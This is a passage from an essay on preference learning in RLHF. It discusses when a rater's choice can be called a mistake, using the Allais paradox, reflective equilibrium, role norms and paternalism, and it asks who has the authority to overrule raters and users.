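Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent if we understand rationality as structural, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than as reasoning inside the person. We can then say that someone's preferences conflict and ask what would make them coherent, without supposing that a hidden part of the mind already has the answer. This meets the psychological objection, but coherence alone may not single out one set of preferences. Someone who accepts expected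 utility and has chosen 1 and 4 can restore coherence by giving up either choice.

Another reply is to purify preferences only where a true preference exists. The objection is weak against correcting a rater who overlooked a bug, because the rater already wanted a program that works. It is much stronger when a learner must rank every pair of responses, since SuperReasoner might have no preference between some of them. Bernheim and Rangel's standard leaves those pairs unranked.

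Infante and colleagues offer a more modest use for the doctor's calculation. A doctor has to choose something, and a consistent model of the patient's answers may be the best available guide, provided that nobody mistakes the model for the patient's hidden preferences. They compare this to an economist who has to assign one home address to each person who has two. A reward model could likewise be a consistent summary that lets training go ahead. If its scores differed from a rater's judgement, the difference would not by itself be evidence that the rater was wrong.

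### Revising judgements and principles together

John Rawls described another way to resolve such conflicts in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We begin with judgements we make calmly and confidently, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He applied this method to justice, but people can also apply it to their own preferences.

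Savage, for example, first violated his own theory and then convinced himself that he had made an error, a change of mind that *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) examines. Savage wrote that someone in this position must decide by reflection whether to keep the first impression or accept the theory, and that deduction would typically help little. He gave up his first impression, but someone who read the same argument and rejected the sure-thing principle could also reach an equilibrium.

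A learner that adopted this standard would show people the conflict and let them resolve it, without deciding in advance which choice was the mistake. It would infer that Savage prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and that Allais's sympathisers prefer Gamble 4. But people's answers might depend on how they reflected. In Slovic and Tversky's experiments, Allais's pattern prevailed when people chose both before and after reading an argument, but not when they rated the arguments before choosing.

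### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They point out that raters in RLHF rarely report what they want. Instead, raters judge how well a response follows an instruction or whether it is harmful, which they can do even for a response they would never want themselves. Their judgements are evidence about a standard, such as helpfulness, and depend little on their own preferences.

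Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single reward can't represent options that a person is unable to rank. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a wealthier one without political freedom. If they valued the two equally, an extra $100 in one country should make them choose it. If it doesn't, they have what the paper calls a preferential gap. A reward model can only score the two options equally or score one higher. If the scores are equal, the smallest bonus settles the choice, and a system trained on them might push the person towards a decision they haven't made.

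It is also hard to identify the true preference when people's values change. If someone changes their mind because they have learned something, a learner can aim for the better-informed preference. But people also come to care about different things through practice, deliberate choice or drift, and then neither preference need be better informed than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, let the user's values develop, and refuse to harm others.

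Role norms make some errors easier to identify. If raters are judging whether programs are safe to use, a program that deletes files is worse than one that doesn't, whatever the raters' own tastes. But a learner still has to infer the norms from fallible judgements. A rater who mistakes length for substance will do so whether asked "Which do you prefer?" or "Which is more helpful?", so the learner needs a model of the rater's errors in either case.

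Defenders of preferences can also reply that an assistant's role requires it to learn preferences. An assistant can't help someone choose a career without learning what that person cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and they treat learning each user's preferences as a separate task from learning how to assist. They also accept ordinary reward models for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

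Norms can also be bad or out of date. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that most raters may overlook some kinds of discrimination, and suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts their view of raters' judgements and adds that the data record those judgements at one moment, while users and society keep changing after training.

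In the career-advice example, the standards differ on when choosing the repetitive response B over A was a mistake.

| Standard | When choosing B was a mistake |
|---|---|
| Choice alone | Never |
| Choice under good conditions | When something kept the rater from reading properly, and they choose A under all other conditions |
| Informed desire | When they would want A if they noticed the repetition and understood what each response would do for them |
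| Reflective equilibrium | When they compare the choice with their own principles about good advice and give up the choice |
| Role norms | When A better meets the agreed standard for career advice, whatever the rater prefers |

### Who may overrule a rater

A system is paternalistic when it overrides what people want for themselves on the grounds that it knows better. Discarding a rater's answer isn't always paternalistic. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged on behalf of users, so correcting a contractor's careless answer is more like correcting a faulty report. Refusing a request because it would harm someone else isn't paternalistic either.

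Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and whatever goes there will sell better. They recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". RLHF developers face a similar choice. If they count all answers equally, they let raters' biases into the reward, and if they discount some, they let in their own views about what a bias is. Developers can't avoid influencing the result, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide what is good for users.

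Calling a choice a mistake can hide this question of authority. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a small child's chocolate openly overrules the child, without claiming that the child is mistaken about wanting it. A planner who calls an adult's choice of cake an error seems only to be helping, even if the adult would disagree. Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges on related grounds. They argue that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their own evaluations, while exploiting flaws in their decision-making reduces that control, even when it is done for their benefit.

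The authority could instead come from the person concerned. A smoker who asks for help quitting has given permission to resist some of their later choices. Robert Sugden holds that, without such permission, public decision-makers should regard citizens as the people they work for. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want others to respect those choices.

Raters could be allowed to challenge a correction. The learner could tell a rater which answer it proposed to discount and why, much as Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument against their choice, and then accept the rater's second answer. The explanation would have to be balanced, because hearing only one side could move many people in either direction. In the experiment with 147 people, 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched to obeying the sure-thing principle, and 36% of those who read Allais's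 switched to his pattern. An interviewer who means only to explain might also persuade people, a weakness Mongin notes in an earlier experiment on the Allais choices. Written arguments for both sides would reduce the risk.

Appeals also require a record of who gave each answer, which many RLHF datasets lack. Users, like raters, need a way to object, because the result affects them. Someone who really wants long, repetitive career advice should be able to get it, even from an assistant whose reward model treats length as a bias.

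If a person understands the objection and still disagrees, there is good reason to let them decide matters that mainly affect them, because we can ask them what they want. A defender of informed desire could insist that a fully informed version of them would give in, but nobody can consult that version. Addiction is harder, because their disagreement may itself come from the craving. People could decide in advance, while calm, whose word should count, but this gives the calmer self authority over the later one, and they would need a way to revise the arrangement.
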